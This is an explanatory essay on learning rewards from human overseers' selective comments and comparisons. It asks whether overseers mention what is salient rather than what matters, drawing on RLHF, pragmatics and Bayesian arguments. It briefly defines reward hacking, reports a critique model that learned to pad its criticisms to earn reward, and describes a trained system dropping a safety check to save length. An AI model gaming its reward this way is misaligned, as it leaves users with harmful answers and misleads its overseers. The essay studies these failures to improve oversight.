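# Whether what human overseers choose to mention reflects salience rather than importance

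## How remarks become a learned reward, and what the question is

Developers of AI systems use people's judgements to teach the systems what counts as a good answer. These people, called *overseers*, rate outputs, choose between them or comment on them, and a learning algorithm turns many thousands of their judgements into a numerical score, the *reward*, that steers further training. When overseers decide for themselves which features of an output to comment on, they give *selective feedback*. The developer then has to decide whether they commented on what matters most to them or on what was easiest to notice or put into words.

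Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller to give a feverish child. The answer runs to 900 words. It opens with two paragraphs on the nature of fever and says three times that the child should rest. In the eleventh paragraph, a misplaced decimal point makes the dose ten times too large. An overseer near the end of her shift gives the answer three out of five and writes "Far too long." She is right about the length. If someone had pointed out the decimal error, she would have called the answer dangerous and forgotten about the length, but her feedback doesn't show this.

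### From a judgement to a score

Her comment usually reaches the chatbot indirectly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by trial and error towards whatever earns a high reward, but for a task like answering medical questions, nobody knows how to write the reward down by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a way round this. People supply judgements, the developer fits a *reward model* to them, and the reward model then scores the system's outputs during training, including outputs that no person has read. This saves a great deal of human time, but it also makes errors in the reward model serious, because training pushes the system towards whatever scores well. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for behaviour that earns a high reward but departs from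 what the system's designers wanted.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and lists ten types of feedback, including numerical scores, corrections and remarks in ordinary language. The most common type is the *pairwise comparison*, in which the overseer sees two outputs and marks the better one without having to give a reason. Metz and colleagues found comparisons so widespread that people often use "RLHF" to mean learning from preferences alone, but they consider comparisons a very limited way for people to express what they want.

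To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each output has a reward $r$, and the chance that an overseer chooses A over B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)} + e^{\beta r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If two outputs have equal rewards, the overseer is equally likely to pick either. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the output with the higher reward; at zero she picks at random. Fitting the reward model means adjusting $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula is the two-option case of a broader rule, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies this rule to several kinds of feedback.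 It also writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, $r = \sum_k w_k \phi_k$, where $\phi_k$ is the level of feature $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Reward models for text are neural networks and contain no such list, but one can still ask how much their score changes when a single feature changes.

A comparison shows how much an overseer cares about an error only if the two answers differ in that error and she notices it. Suppose, with invented weights and $\beta = 1$, that every hundred surplus words lowers an answer's reward by 1 point and a wrong dose lowers it by 5. If two answers contain the same wrong dose and one has 300 more surplus words, their rewards differ by 3 and the shorter answer wins about 95 per cent of the time. Any weight on the dose would fit those choices equally well. Now suppose the dose is corrected in the long answer only. An overseer who sees the error in the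 short answer picks the long one about 88 per cent of the time. An overseer who misses it picks the long one about 5 per cent of the time, and a reward model fitted to her choices gives a wrong dose a weight of zero.

A comparison also omits the reason for the choice. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out that the chosen answer may be only slightly better, in a respect that nobody stated. Written comments could supply the reason, and developers have begun to use them to train *generative reward models*, which write a critique of two answers before naming the better one. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 20 to 30 per cent of such models' correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. To correct this, they reward the model for agreeing with a human critique. Another language model extracts the core points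 from both critiques, discards the nitpicking, and computes an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's points that the human also made) with recall (the share of the human's points that the model found). If the verdict is right and F1 exceeds 0.5, the model earns a bonus.

If the overseer mentions only length and the extraction keeps that as a core point, a critique that mentions only length scores 1, and one that mentions only the dose scores 0. A critique with both points scores two thirds and keeps the bonus. Adding a third true observation, such as that the answer never gives the maximum number of doses per day, lowers the score to exactly 0.5, which is too low for the bonus. The filter against nitpicking could help by removing the complaint about length as petty, but it can't add the missing point about the dose.

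The figure of 20 to 30 per cent depends on the same measure. Wang and colleagues counted a critique as flawed when it failed to match the human one, so a model that caught the decimal point but ignored the length would have counted as a failure. They tested the measure on 49 critiques that they had labelled as correct or incorrect. When their strongest language model judged critiques by their similarity to the human's core points, it agreed with the labels in 92 per cent of cases, against 73 per cent when it judged them without human help. This is decent evidence that human critiques help identify which critiques are sound, but the sample is too small to show how well the measure handles rare errors that the human overlooked.

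Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep more of the structure of a comment. They train one component to write a checklist of key points for each pair of answers, with human critiques as the source, and a second component to mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect in a model's critique. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the three counts, the critique scores

$$\frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

If the checklist contains only "too long", a critique that also points out the wrong dose scores 1, the same as a critique that leaves it out. Li and colleagues had human critiques for 12,000 of their 60,000 training examples, and the checklist writer extends the supervision to the other 48,000. Points that overseers tend to leave out may therefore also be missing from checklists for answers on which no overseer commented. However, the checklist writer also earns reward when its checklists rank critiques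 with the right verdict above critiques with the wrong one, so it can learn to include points that influenced the overseers' choices but didn't appear in their comments.

There are sparer methods too, including algorithms that learn from nothing but the names of the features an overseer picked out.

### Salience, mention, judgement weight and importance

To say that the overseer "cares about length" runs together several things that the argument needs to keep apart.

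*Salience* is how readily a feature draws attention or comes to mind. The length of the answer has *perceptual salience* because the overseer can notice it from a glance at the scroll bar. *Cognitive salience* is how readily something comes to mind when she is deciding what to write, whether or not anything on the screen points to it. If she has typed "too long" forty times that afternoon, the phrase will come to mind easily when she reviews the next answer. Psychologists call the ease with which instances or considerations come to mind *availability*.

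An overseer *mentions* a feature when she names it without being asked about it. A mention is a kind of *verbal report*, a person's own account of what she noticed, thought or was influenced by. *Judgement weight* is how strongly a feature actually affects her ratings or choices. A researcher has to estimate it from many ratings of outputs in which the feature varies.

*Importance* is how much the feature would count in her evaluation if she had considered everything relevant. It is the hardest of the four to measure because she has not made that judgement. The judgement would still be hers, so if she had considered everything and not objected to a tenfold overdose, the problem would lie in her values, and paying better attention would not fix it.

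Consumer research has a similar scheme, the accessibility-diagnosticity framework, which Weingarten and Hutchinson (2016) credit to Feldman and Lynch in 1988. Accessibility is the likelihood that a person perceives or recalls a piece of information. Diagnosticity is how relevant and valid the information seems to that person. An evaluation depends on both, so a relevant fact that the person neither perceives nor recalls doesn't affect the evaluation. In the terms used above, low salience can reduce judgement weight to zero even when importance is high, as it does for the decimal point.

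A small change to the case can alter any one of the four without altering the other three. Printing the wrong dose in bold makes it more salient, but a pharmacist who checks every dose by habit would have found it anyway, marked the answer down and written about it. Removing the comment box stops an overseer from mentioning the error, but she still notices it and scores the answer 1 because of it. Two overseers may both write "far too long", but one deducts two points for it while the other writes it under every long answer and deducts nothing, so the same remark goes with very different judgement weights.

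Importance can also change while salience stays the same. Suppose the user is a novelist who asked for an answer containing a mistake that a character might believe, with fatal results. The overseer doesn't know this, so she sees the same text and gives the same comment and rating as before. But if she had considered everything relevant, she would no longer count the wrong dose against the answer.

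### Importance in general and importance in one comparison

A feature can matter in two senses. It has *general importance* if changing its level, within the range it might take, would change the evaluation. It has *importance in one comparison* only if the two options differ on it. A correct dose has great general importance in medical advice, but it made no difference to the choice in the comparison where both answers had the same wrong dose. If the reward is a sum of separate contributions from each feature, a level that both options share cancels out, whatever the feature's weight. That level may still affect the answer to another question, such as whether either answer is fit to send.

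People do not always ignore a feature that both options share. *Subjective Importance of a Common Feature Decides Its Consideration in Multi-attribute Decision-making* reports that whether they consider it depends on how important they find it. So an overseer may well complain about the dose even when both answers get it wrong. Her remark would then be a good guide to how important the dose is in general, but it would not explain why she preferred the shorter answer.

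Market researchers met the same ambiguity in the 1960s, when they wanted to know which features of a product sell it. Myers and Alpert (1968), in *Determinant Buying Attitudes*, argued that only a few of people's many attitudes towards a product determine what they buy. In their standard example, car buyers call safety important but see little difference in safety between models, so it does not decide which car they choose. To find the features that do, they multiplied each feature's rated importance by a rating of how much the brands differ on it.

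Buyers may see no difference in safety between cars because the cars are equally safe, or because the buyers cannot tell which is safer. Myers and Alpert's score treats both cases the same, which is reasonable for a seller who wants to predict the purchase. But the two cases have opposite implications for someone learning a reward. An overseer comparing two answers is right to judge them on other things if both give the same dose, but if one dose is lethal and she has not noticed, she will still judge them on other things when the dose should decide.

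In *The Convergent Validity of Selected Methods of Determinant Attribute Identification*, Lindgren tried the procedure on 237 students who reported for seven weeks which of six fast-food chains they had visited. Good food ranked first of nine features in rated importance. Fast service ranked third, but the students saw less difference between the chains in speed than in any other feature, and its Myers–Alpert score was the lowest of the nine. The order changed again when Lindgren asked the students why they had eaten where they did. They gave no reason for 436 of the 1,311 purchases. Of the reasons that referred to a feature of the chain, location made up 32 per cent, fast service 18 per cent and food quality 11 per cent.

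The students need not be mistaken about their reasons. Someone who finds the food good enough at two chains will go to the nearer one and truthfully give distance as the reason. But it would be a mistake to treat the tally of reasons as a measure of general importance, since it would rank quick service above good food for people who rank good food higher when asked directly.

In *The Validity of Attribute-Importance Measurement*, Van Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues (2007) reviewed the ten most common ways of measuring how important a product feature is and found that they disagree. The researchers attributed this to importance having several dimensions, which different methods measure. A feature is *salient* if it comes readily to mind when people think of the product, *relevant* if it bears on their values and desires, and *determinant* if it decides their judgements in an actual choice.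 In the existing studies they re-examined, methods for the same dimension agreed far better than the literature as a whole had suggested. Because they proposed the grouping after those studies were done, this agreement supports it less than a successful prediction would.

In these terms salience is cognitive salience, relevance is close to general importance, and determinance is judgement weight in a particular choice. Inviting people to write whatever they like comes closest to measuring salience. In *The Validity of Alternative Measures of Attribute Importance*, Martin and Winteregg review several such methods and judge that asking people to list important features probably measures salience, because it makes them search their memory for features. One study in their review compared six measures for two products and found correlations between .15 and .68, with only 4 of 30 above .50. Some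 of that spread is surely noise. Another study puts the test-retest reliability of importance weights at between .38 and .54, and two measures that unreliable could hardly correlate above .5 even if they measured the same thing. A third study reports much better reliability, .71 to .81, so it is unclear how much to correct for noise. Martin and Winteregg suspect that the measures diverge most for people with little practice in making the choice. College students, for example, had thought about where to spend a holiday but had rarely bought a car.

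Salience cannot account for every such gap. *Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy* reports a discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people choose between hypothetical options whose features vary by design. When the physicians rated seven considerations directly, their ratings were nearly even, with fetal safety receiving 15.63 per cent of the total and the drug's efficacy 15.76. Their choices implied weights of 71.07 per cent for fetal safety and 5.61 per cent for efficacy. The questionnaire had named all seven considerations, so none was hidden from the physicians. A rating scale lets respondents call everything important, whereas choosing between options makes them trade one consideration against another. But the weights implied by choices depend on how wide a range of risk the designers put into the hypothetical options. Stated importance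 and judgement weight are therefore both imperfect measures of importance.

### What silence can mean

The definitions face their hardest test when an overseer says nothing about a feature, because very different states of mind produce the same blank.

The dose has the highest general importance of any feature in the answer, but overseers don't remark on it when it is correct. Ten thousand comments on answers with correct doses might never contain the word "dose". Complaints only show what matters among the things that go wrong. To learn how much a correct dose matters, the developer needs answers in which the dose is wrong and an overseer who notices.

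Or suppose the error is glaring, such as a recommendation to take a litre of syrup. The overseer scores the answer 1 but writes about the answer's length, because anyone can see that a litre is too much. People leave out what they expect their audience to know already. The resulting gap between how often things are true and how often people say them is called *reporting bias*. This case also limits any claim that salience produces mention. A more noticeable feature gets more remarks up to a point, but beyond that it may be too obvious to mention.

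A feature can also go unmentioned because it is awkward or tiring to explain. The overseer may sense that something is wrong with the dosing paragraph, but to say why, she would have to look up the syrup's concentration and do some arithmetic, while "far too long" takes a second to type. Or she may find the answer faintly contemptuous of a frightened parent but be unable to point to the sentence that makes it so. Metz and colleagues' formal account of feedback allows for this by making what the overseer says depend on her state at the time, including what she knows and how exhausted she is. They add that current RLHF methods often leave such context out.

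In the opening case, she never saw the decimal point. An error she has not seen does not affect her comments, scores or choices, so collecting more of the same feedback from her does not help. The glaring error and the one she felt but could not explain both lower her score, so a learner with enough ratings can recover their weight without her comments. It can also infer the weight of the correct dose once she compares it with a wrong one that she notices.

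The overseer may also have said nothing because she saw the feature, thought about it and decided that it did not matter. Her silence shows that the feature is unimportant only in that case, but it is natural to read silence that way. If a colleague goes through a draft closely and says only that it is too long, the writer concludes that the content is sound. This is *pragmatic inference*, which means reading more into a remark than it says, on the assumption that the speaker chose it to be informative. The inference works for the colleague because she read the draft closely and would have said something if the content were wrong. Neither assumption holds for the overseer at the end of her shift.

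### The argument

The worry about selective feedback can now take the form of an argument, with three premises and a conclusion.

1. Of two equally important features, overseers more often mention the more salient one.
2. In the oversight of AI systems, salience and importance diverge often enough to matter.
3. Learning methods treat mention as evidence of importance and silence as evidence of irrelevance.
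4. So learned rewards give too much weight to salient features and too little to hidden ones.

A further claim is separate, and it could be false even if the other four are true:

5. Better *elicitation* can correct the distortion. Elicitation is the way a developer asks for feedback, including the question, the options, the order and the prompts.

"Too much weight" in (4) means too much relative to other features. The absolute size of a weight has no meaning, because multiplying every reward by ten and dividing $\beta$ by ten leaves all the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged. If a wrong dose should lower the reward as much as 500 surplus words do, but the reward model lowers it only as much as 50 would, then length is overweighted by a factor of ten, and a system in training will drop a safety check to save a paragraph.

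The first premise compares features of equal importance because a raw correlation between salience and mention would prove nothing. Hair and Bond (2017) conclude from theory and evidence that people are more likely to notice, think about and remember attributes they consider important. Where that holds, a salient feature is often salient *because* it is important, and mention is a fair guide to importance. This is also the best reason to doubt the second premise. A pharmacist reading the painkiller answer, for example, would have noticed the dose first.

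Whether a divergence between salience and importance matters depends on how much harm a missed problem does, as well as how often problems are missed. Overseers who comment on the right thing in 999 answers out of 1,000 may still leave a dangerous gap if the remaining answer recommends an overdose, while very frequent complaints about semicolons could do little harm.

The third premise holds more strongly for some methods than for others. Under the F1 bonus of Wang and colleagues, a model can lose reward by raising too many points that the human did not. Under the checklist score of Li and colleagues, such points neither add to the reward nor reduce it. The premise would not apply to a method that learned only from comparisons, since that method would ignore what the overseer mentioned. The conclusion (4) would still hold, however, if the overseer's choices had missed the same things as her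 comments. A biased reward model would therefore not by itself show that selective comments caused the bias.

The step from the premises to (4) also needs two assumptions. The first is that overseers share the bias. If one of them overlooks doses and another overlooks tone, pooling their comments covers both, but if all of them overlook the eleventh paragraph, adding more overseers will make the developer more confident without revealing the omission. The second is that nothing else in training corrects for what overseers miss, such as an automatic check of every dose against a reference work. A developer can add such a check without asking overseers anything new, so the conclusion can fail for a particular system even if all three premises hold.

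Asking the overseer specific questions can address (5), but only for errors that someone has anticipated. "Is every dose in this answer correct?" would probably have led the overseer to look again at the decimal point. Nobody will think to ask such a question about an unfamiliar error. A form with a hundred of these questions would take longer to fill in than the answer took to read, and it would draw her attention to more than ninety features that she had been right to ignore.

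## The inference from what is said to what matters

People draw conclusions from what others leave unsaid, and they are usually right to. Suppose a guide who knows mushrooms looks into a tourist's basket and says only that the green ones taste best. The tourist can conclude that the green ones aren't poisonous, because the guide knew the tourist was going to eat them, and a warning would have been more useful than a tip about flavour. A learning method that treats mention as a sign of importance and silence as a sign of irrelevance relies on the same reasoning. The third premise therefore describes a reasonable way to learn, and it has worked well in several experiments.

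### Why a choice of words is evidence

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners can reason this way because they assume speakers are cooperating with them. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, summarise Grice's maxims for a cooperative speaker: be truthful, relevant, informative and clear. A listener who assumes the speaker follows these maxims can work back from her words to what she must have meant. "Some of the students passed" suggests that some failed, because a speaker who knew all had passed would have said so. Grice called this extra meaning an *implicature*.

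The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model puts the reasoning into probabilities. It has three parts, each built on the one before:

$$P_{\text{Lit}}(w \mid u) \propto \mathbb{1}[u \text{ is true in } w]\,P(w)$$

$$P_S(u \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\alpha \log P_{\text{Lit}}(w \mid u)\big)$$

$$P_L(w \mid u) \propto P_S(u \mid w)\,P(w)$$

Here $w$ is a state of the world and $u$ is an utterance. The literal listener (Lit) rules out the states in which the utterance is false. The speaker ($S$) favours utterances that would make a literal listener confident of the truth, and $\alpha$ sets how consistently she picks the best one. The pragmatic listener ($L$) hears the utterance and uses Bayes' rule to infer which state would have led such a speaker to choose it.

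Goodman and Frank's example has three faces, one with a hat and glasses, one with glasses only and one with neither. The speaker says "my friend has glasses", and her only alternative was "my friend has a hat". A literal listener would think the first two faces equally likely. But a speaker whose friend wore both could have said "hat", which fits only one face. The parameter $\alpha$ measures how rational the listener takes the speaker to be. With $\alpha = 1$ and all faces equally likely beforehand, a speaker whose friend wears both would say "glasses" only one time in three, while a speaker whose friend wears just glasses would say it every time. The listener can therefore infer from her not saying "hat" that the odds are 3 to 1 that the friend has no hat. The inference is stronger if he takes her to be more rational, and with $\alpha = 4$ the odds rise to 17 to 1.

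When the model is applied to oversight, possible reward functions replace the faces and possible comments replace the two sentences. An overseer who thought the dose was lethal would be unlikely to comment "Far too long", because she could have said the dose was lethal instead, so the listener concludes that the dose is fine.

### Learning a reward from remarks

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) used a game as its test. One player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes, and a teacher, the only one who could see what each shape was worth, sent a message after every round. The researchers used the messages from 104 human pairs to design artificial learners. Their literal learner works out how positive a message is and which features it concerns, then fits feature weights by linear regression. It credits whatever the robot has just collected when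 the teacher writes "Good job", and lowers the weight of yellow when the teacher writes "I think Yellow is bad".

The pragmatic learner adds two rules to the literal one. It counts a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise, and after each message it lowers its estimate for every feature the message did not refer to. When new human teachers taught the learners live, the literal learner averaged 34.7 per cent of the highest possible score and the pragmatic learner 42.8 per cent. Human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores, averaged 44.3 per cent.

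This is strong evidence that a developer can gain by treating whatever overseers don't mention as irrelevant, although the experiment tested the two additions together and some of the gain may have come from the other. The game also suited the rule, because its three colours and three shapes were all in plain view and easy to name, so a teacher had little to overlook. In the painkiller case, overseers never remark on a correct dose, so the rule would lower the estimated value of a correct dose each time they commented on something else.

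Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, bring in RSA itself and change the speaker's aim. She now chooses the utterance that will earn the listener the most reward over the next $H$ choices:

$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}(u) + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big)\,U_{\text{future}}(u)$$

The first term is the reward the listener can expect from the choice in front of him, and the second is his average reward in situations that neither he nor the speaker has seen yet. In a simulation with mushrooms, a speaker with a short horizon points the listener to the best mushroom in the patch. A speaker with a long horizon describes the value of green, which makes no difference in this patch but matters most across the others. So a remark can be about what matters in one comparison or what matters in general, depending on what the speaker thinks the remark is for.

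People adjusted in the same way. Ninety-nine participants acted as guides for tourists and produced 2,772 utterances. They favoured instructions when the tourist would visit only the visible patch, and descriptions when the tourist would go on to other patches alone. The average reward in future patches was 0.79 for a literal listener, 0.83 and 0.91 for two listeners that assumed a fixed horizon, and 0.94 for a listener that inferred the horizon together with the reward.

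An overseer who writes "far too long" is probably thinking about the answer on her screen, so her horizon is close to 1. The developer uses her comment to train a system that will answer millions of other questions. A learner that assumes she was describing her general values will read too much into both her complaint and what she didn't mention.

The guides, however, knew the value of every feature and built their utterances from drop-down menus that listed the options. Every feature was easy to notice and put into words, so salience had little chance to override importance in what they chose to mention. The experiment shows that people choose helpfully among things they have in mind, but that half of the third premise was never much in doubt.

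### Turning silence into training data

In Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, silence goes further and produces new training examples. Their method starts with a pairwise comparison, such as which of two mushrooms is better. It then asks the same question about each feature, such as whether the person prefers the colour of mushroom A or of mushroom B. The reward is a weighted sum of feature rewards, and training minimises a joint loss:

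$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{examples}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{features}}$$

Both parts are negative log-likelihoods under the Bradley–Terry model. $L_{\text{examples}}$ adds up $-\log P(A \succ B)$ over the recorded choices between whole mushrooms, and $L_{\text{features}}$ does the same for the choices between single features. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two, and $\lambda = 0.5$ gave the best results.

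The person also says which features were important for the choice, and the method infers that every feature she left out was irrelevant. Swapping an irrelevant feature's values between the two mushrooms can't change which one she prefers, so the method makes the swap and adds the new pair to the training data under the original label. In Peng and colleagues' example, a person prefers $\langle 0, 1\rangle$ to $\langle 10, 2\rangle$ and names only the first feature, perhaps the poison content. Swapping the second feature gives a new labelled pair, in which $\langle 0, 2\rangle$ beats $\langle 10, 1\rangle$. The method makes every possible combination of swaps, so if she names one feature out of six, a single judgement can yield up to 31 additional pairs.

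Peng and colleagues considered a bolder version, in which an unmentioned feature may take any value, but chose a more cautious one that only exchanges values already present in the pair. The choice matters when an overseer doesn't mention a feature that both options share. If both answers give the same wrong dose, exchanging the doses changes nothing, so the cautious version does no harm. The bolder version would imply that the overseer's preference survives any change in either dose.

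In simulations with perfect answers, the full method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than the alternatives did. Peng and colleagues varied how many of the six mushroom features affected the reward (all, half or one). As expected, the advantage was largest when few did, because the silence rule is then right about most features. Adding swaps to plain comparisons also helped, even without feature questions.

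The second task was booking flights, which had eight features, such as price, airline and number of stops. For 20 randomly chosen reward functions, the descriptions came from real people in an earlier dataset, and the language model GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features. The full method again beat plain comparisons, even with messy descriptions such as "american or delta prefered".

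In their user study, Peng and colleagues gave 36 people 30 pairs of mushrooms each. Twelve people only compared the mushrooms, twelve also answered the feature questions, and twelve did both and described the important features. Rewards learned from the last group's answers were again the most accurate. The feature questions made it harder for people to describe their preferences (p = 0.02), made them more frustrated (p = 0.01) and took them longer (p = 0.03). The group that also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase on any of these measures (p = 0.43, 0.19 and 0.41). Peng and colleagues suggest that describing important features is more natural than giving feedback on all of them, but this group had to do both. With groups this small, noise is at least as likely an explanation, and the study can't show that writing the descriptions took no effort.

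A larger limitation is that researchers told the participants what mattered. Peng and colleagues gave theirs the reward function, trained them to read it and asked them to judge mushrooms by it. The people in the flight dataset were describing preferences that researchers had assigned to them. These results therefore don't show whether an overseer with her own values would name the right features.

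Swapping the colours of two mushrooms is trivial in a simulation, but chatbots produce text, and Peng and colleagues admit that it may be hard to swap a property such as toxicity between two pieces of text.

### Rewarding a model for making the human's points

The method of Wang and colleagues, which gives a bonus to critiques that match a human's core points, needs no swaps and works directly on text. If the human made $h$ core points, the model made $g$, and $t$ of them match, the F1 score is

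$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{h + g}.$$

Every core point the model makes adds to $g$, whether or not the point is sound. The language model that does the matching receives the two critiques but not the answers they discuss, so it cannot check whether an unmatched point is correct.

This matters more when the human wrote less. Suppose the model makes all of the human's points and $x$ further sound ones that the human missed. F1 is then $2h/(2h + x)$, which stays above the threshold of 0.5 as long as $x$ is less than $2h$. After a three-point human critique, the model can add five points and keep its bonus, but after a one-point critique such as "far too long" it can add only one. A special rule for fatal errors applies only to those the human found. If the human's critique identifies one, that error becomes its only core point, and a model that finds it too and adds two sound observations scores exactly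 0.5 and gets no bonus.

Wang and colleagues had a reason to penalise extra points. Recall, the share of the human's points that the model makes, doesn't penalise them. In their test on 49 labelled critiques, recall over all the human's points agreed with the labels in 94 per cent of cases, the best result of any measure. But when they trained on recall, the model learned to produce too many criticisms and did worse on benchmarks. F1 discourages this padding by penalising extra points, but it also penalises valid points that the human missed.

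On average, the human critiques still helped. Removing the bonus from the smaller of the two models lowered accuracy on all seven benchmarks, by between 0.4 and 3.2 percentage points. Several of these benchmarks take human choices as the correct answer, so they would not reveal errors that people generally overlook. But the largest drop was on RewardBench 2, where some labels come from checkable facts, so the points people wrote down did seem to direct the model towards real faults.

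### How a true remark produces a false label

The swapping rule shows most clearly what goes wrong when an overseer leaves out something that matters. Suppose an option has two features, colour and safety, each either 0 or 1, and the overseer's true reward is

$$r = \text{colour} + 3 \times \text{safety}.$$

Option 1 is (1, 1), with a reward of 4, and option 2 is (0, 0), with a reward of 0. The overseer correctly chooses option 1. When asked what was important, she says "the colour". The better colour does count in favour of option 1, so her answer is true, though incomplete.

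The method infers that safety was irrelevant and swaps it. The new pair is (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the first labelled as better. By her own values, the first is worth 1 and the second is worth 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 1$, she would have agreed with the label about 12 per cent of the time if she had been shown this pair.

Now fit weights $w_c$ for colour and $w_s$ for safety to the two labels. The options in the original pair differ in reward by $w_c + w_s$ and those in the new pair by $w_c - w_s$, so the loss is

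$$L = \log\big(1 + e^{-(w_c + w_s)}\big) + \log\big(1 + e^{-(w_c - w_s)}\big).$$

Replacing $w_s$ with $-w_s$ turns each term into the other, so the loss is symmetric about $w_s = 0$. It is also strictly convex in $w_s$, because each term is, so the best safety weight is zero for every value of $w_c$. The original label alone constrains only the sum of the two weights, which leaves open whether safety matters. With the swap, the fitted weight wrongly implies that safety doesn't matter.

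More overseers help only if some of them name safety. Suppose that many overseers see this pair and choose option 1, and each names exactly one feature, colour with probability $p$ and safety otherwise. Those who name safety produce the opposite synthetic label, in which (0, 1) beats (1, 0). The sum and the difference of the weights can vary independently, and only the synthetic labels bear on the difference. The loss is lowest when

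$$w_c - w_s = \log\frac{p}{1 - p}.$$

So the learned gap between the two weights is the log odds that overseers name colour rather than safety. The true gap is $-2$, and the method recovers it only if they name colour 12 per cent of the time. If colour is easier to see and they name it 80 per cent of the time, the learned gap is about $+1.4$, and the learner ranks colour above safety.

The feature questions in Peng and colleagues' joint loss would not necessarily fix this. If asked directly, the overseer would say she prefers the safety of option 1, and the model would learn that safe is better than unsafe. But the model learns how much weight to give safety relative to colour separately, from comparisons between whole options, including the false one.

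### How much a mention is worth

Mention is sometimes good evidence of importance and sometimes worthless, and Bayes' rule gives the condition. Let $I$ mean that a feature is important, $\bar I$ that it isn't, $M$ that the overseer mentions it, and $s$ how salient it is. Bayes' rule gives the probability of $I$ after a mention as $P(M \mid I, s)\,P(I \mid s)/P(M \mid s)$, and likewise for $\bar I$. Dividing one by the other cancels $P(M \mid s)$:

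$$\frac{P(I \mid M, s)}{P(\bar I \mid M, s)} = \frac{P(I \mid s)}{P(\bar I \mid s)} \times \frac{P(M \mid I, s)}{P(M \mid \bar I, s)}$$

After an overseer mentions a feature, the odds that it is important are the prior odds times a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how often overseers mention important features divided by how often they mention unimportant features that are equally salient. If the two rates are equal, the mention is no evidence of importance, even if overseers mention important features often.

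If salience alone drives mention, overseers mention a feature with a probability $g(s)$ that depends only on its salience $s$. The likelihood ratio is then $g(s)/g(s) = 1$, so the mention does not change the odds that the feature is important. Mentioned features may still be important more often than others, because in many settings salient features tend to be important. But the prior odds already include that correlation, and the developer could have inferred as much from the feature's salience without asking anyone to comment.

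Silence needs a ratio of its own:

$$\frac{1 - P(M \mid I, s)}{1 - P(M \mid \bar I, s)}$$

The two ratios can differ greatly in strength. Suppose, using invented numbers for the painkiller answer, that overseers complain about length 60 per cent of the time when it matters to them and 50 per cent of the time when it doesn't. A complaint then multiplies the odds that length matters by 1.2 and silence multiplies them by 0.8, so both are weak evidence. For a misplaced decimal point in the eleventh paragraph, suppose the figures are 5 per cent and 0.1 per cent. A mention then multiplies the odds by 50, while silence barely changes them, multiplying them by 0.95.

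This holds for any hidden feature. The denominator of the silence ratio can't exceed 1, so the ratio is never below $1 - P(M \mid I, s)$. If overseers mention important features of a given visibility at most one time in twenty, one overseer's silence can lower the odds that such a feature is important by at most 5 per cent. The swapping rule treats silence as proof of irrelevance, which is justified only if the ratio is zero, and that requires overseers to mention every important feature every time. Participants with a written reward function in front of them may come close to doing this. For the overseer at the end of her shift, the rule errs most on the features that are hardest to see.

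An overseer's silence about something can even be evidence that it matters, because overseers, like people who write photo captions, leave out what seems too obvious to mention.

Many silences can together be strong evidence if they are independent. With the numbers above, the silence of 100 overseers multiplies the odds on the decimal point by $0.951^{100}$, lowering them about 150-fold. But if all of them skim past the eleventh paragraph, their silences are not independent, and a learner that multiplies this way will assign a very high probability to a false conclusion.

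### Modelling an inattentive speaker

Defenders of pragmatic inference can reasonably reply that the listener should use a better model of the speaker. RSA does not require the speaker to have seen everything. Goodman and Frank themselves describe the assumption that speakers are rational as "perhaps optimistic", and they add terms for speakers who are uncertain or who find some utterances harder to produce.

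Human listeners do make such allowances. In an experiment by Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, 50 people read short stories such as one about Laura, who has received three letters of a kind that almost always contain cheques. She says, "Some of the letters have checks inside." When she had looked at all three, participants bet that two contained cheques rather than three. When she had looked at only one or two, this "not all" inference disappeared. The model reproduces the effect by averaging over what the speaker might have observed, $o$, given her access, $a$:

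$$P_S(u \mid w, a) = \sum_o P_S(u \mid o, a)\,P(o \mid a, w)$$

The same correction works for an overseer. Suppose a perfectly cooperative overseer notices a feature with probability $n$, and mentions it only if she notices it and it is important, in which case she always does. A mention then proves importance, and the silence ratio is $1 - n$. At $n = 1$ this is the swapping rule. At $n = 0.05$, her silence is almost no evidence that the feature is unimportant, and the learner can allow for that if it knows $n$.

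In Goodman and Stuhlmüller's model, both sides know what the speaker, Laura, had access to because she says how many letters she has opened. Overseers don't usually report which paragraphs they read, and what they notice varies with the feature, the person and the hour. The developer can't work out from comments alone how often overseers notice something. If they mention 5 per cent of wrong doses, they may notice every wrong dose and think one in twenty worth a remark, or notice one in twenty and remark on them all. The comments would be the same, but the developer should weight a wrong dose very differently in the two cases. To tell them apart, the developer needs evidence from outside the comments, such as how often overseers catch planted errors.

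Even knowing $n$ would not be enough. Importance may itself affect attention, as it does for a pharmacist who looks for the dose first, so the listener needs separate rates for important and unimportant features. It also needs to know what other comments the overseer could have made, how much effort each would have taken, and whether she was commenting on this answer or on answers in general. It can't assign a rate to any feature missing from its own list.

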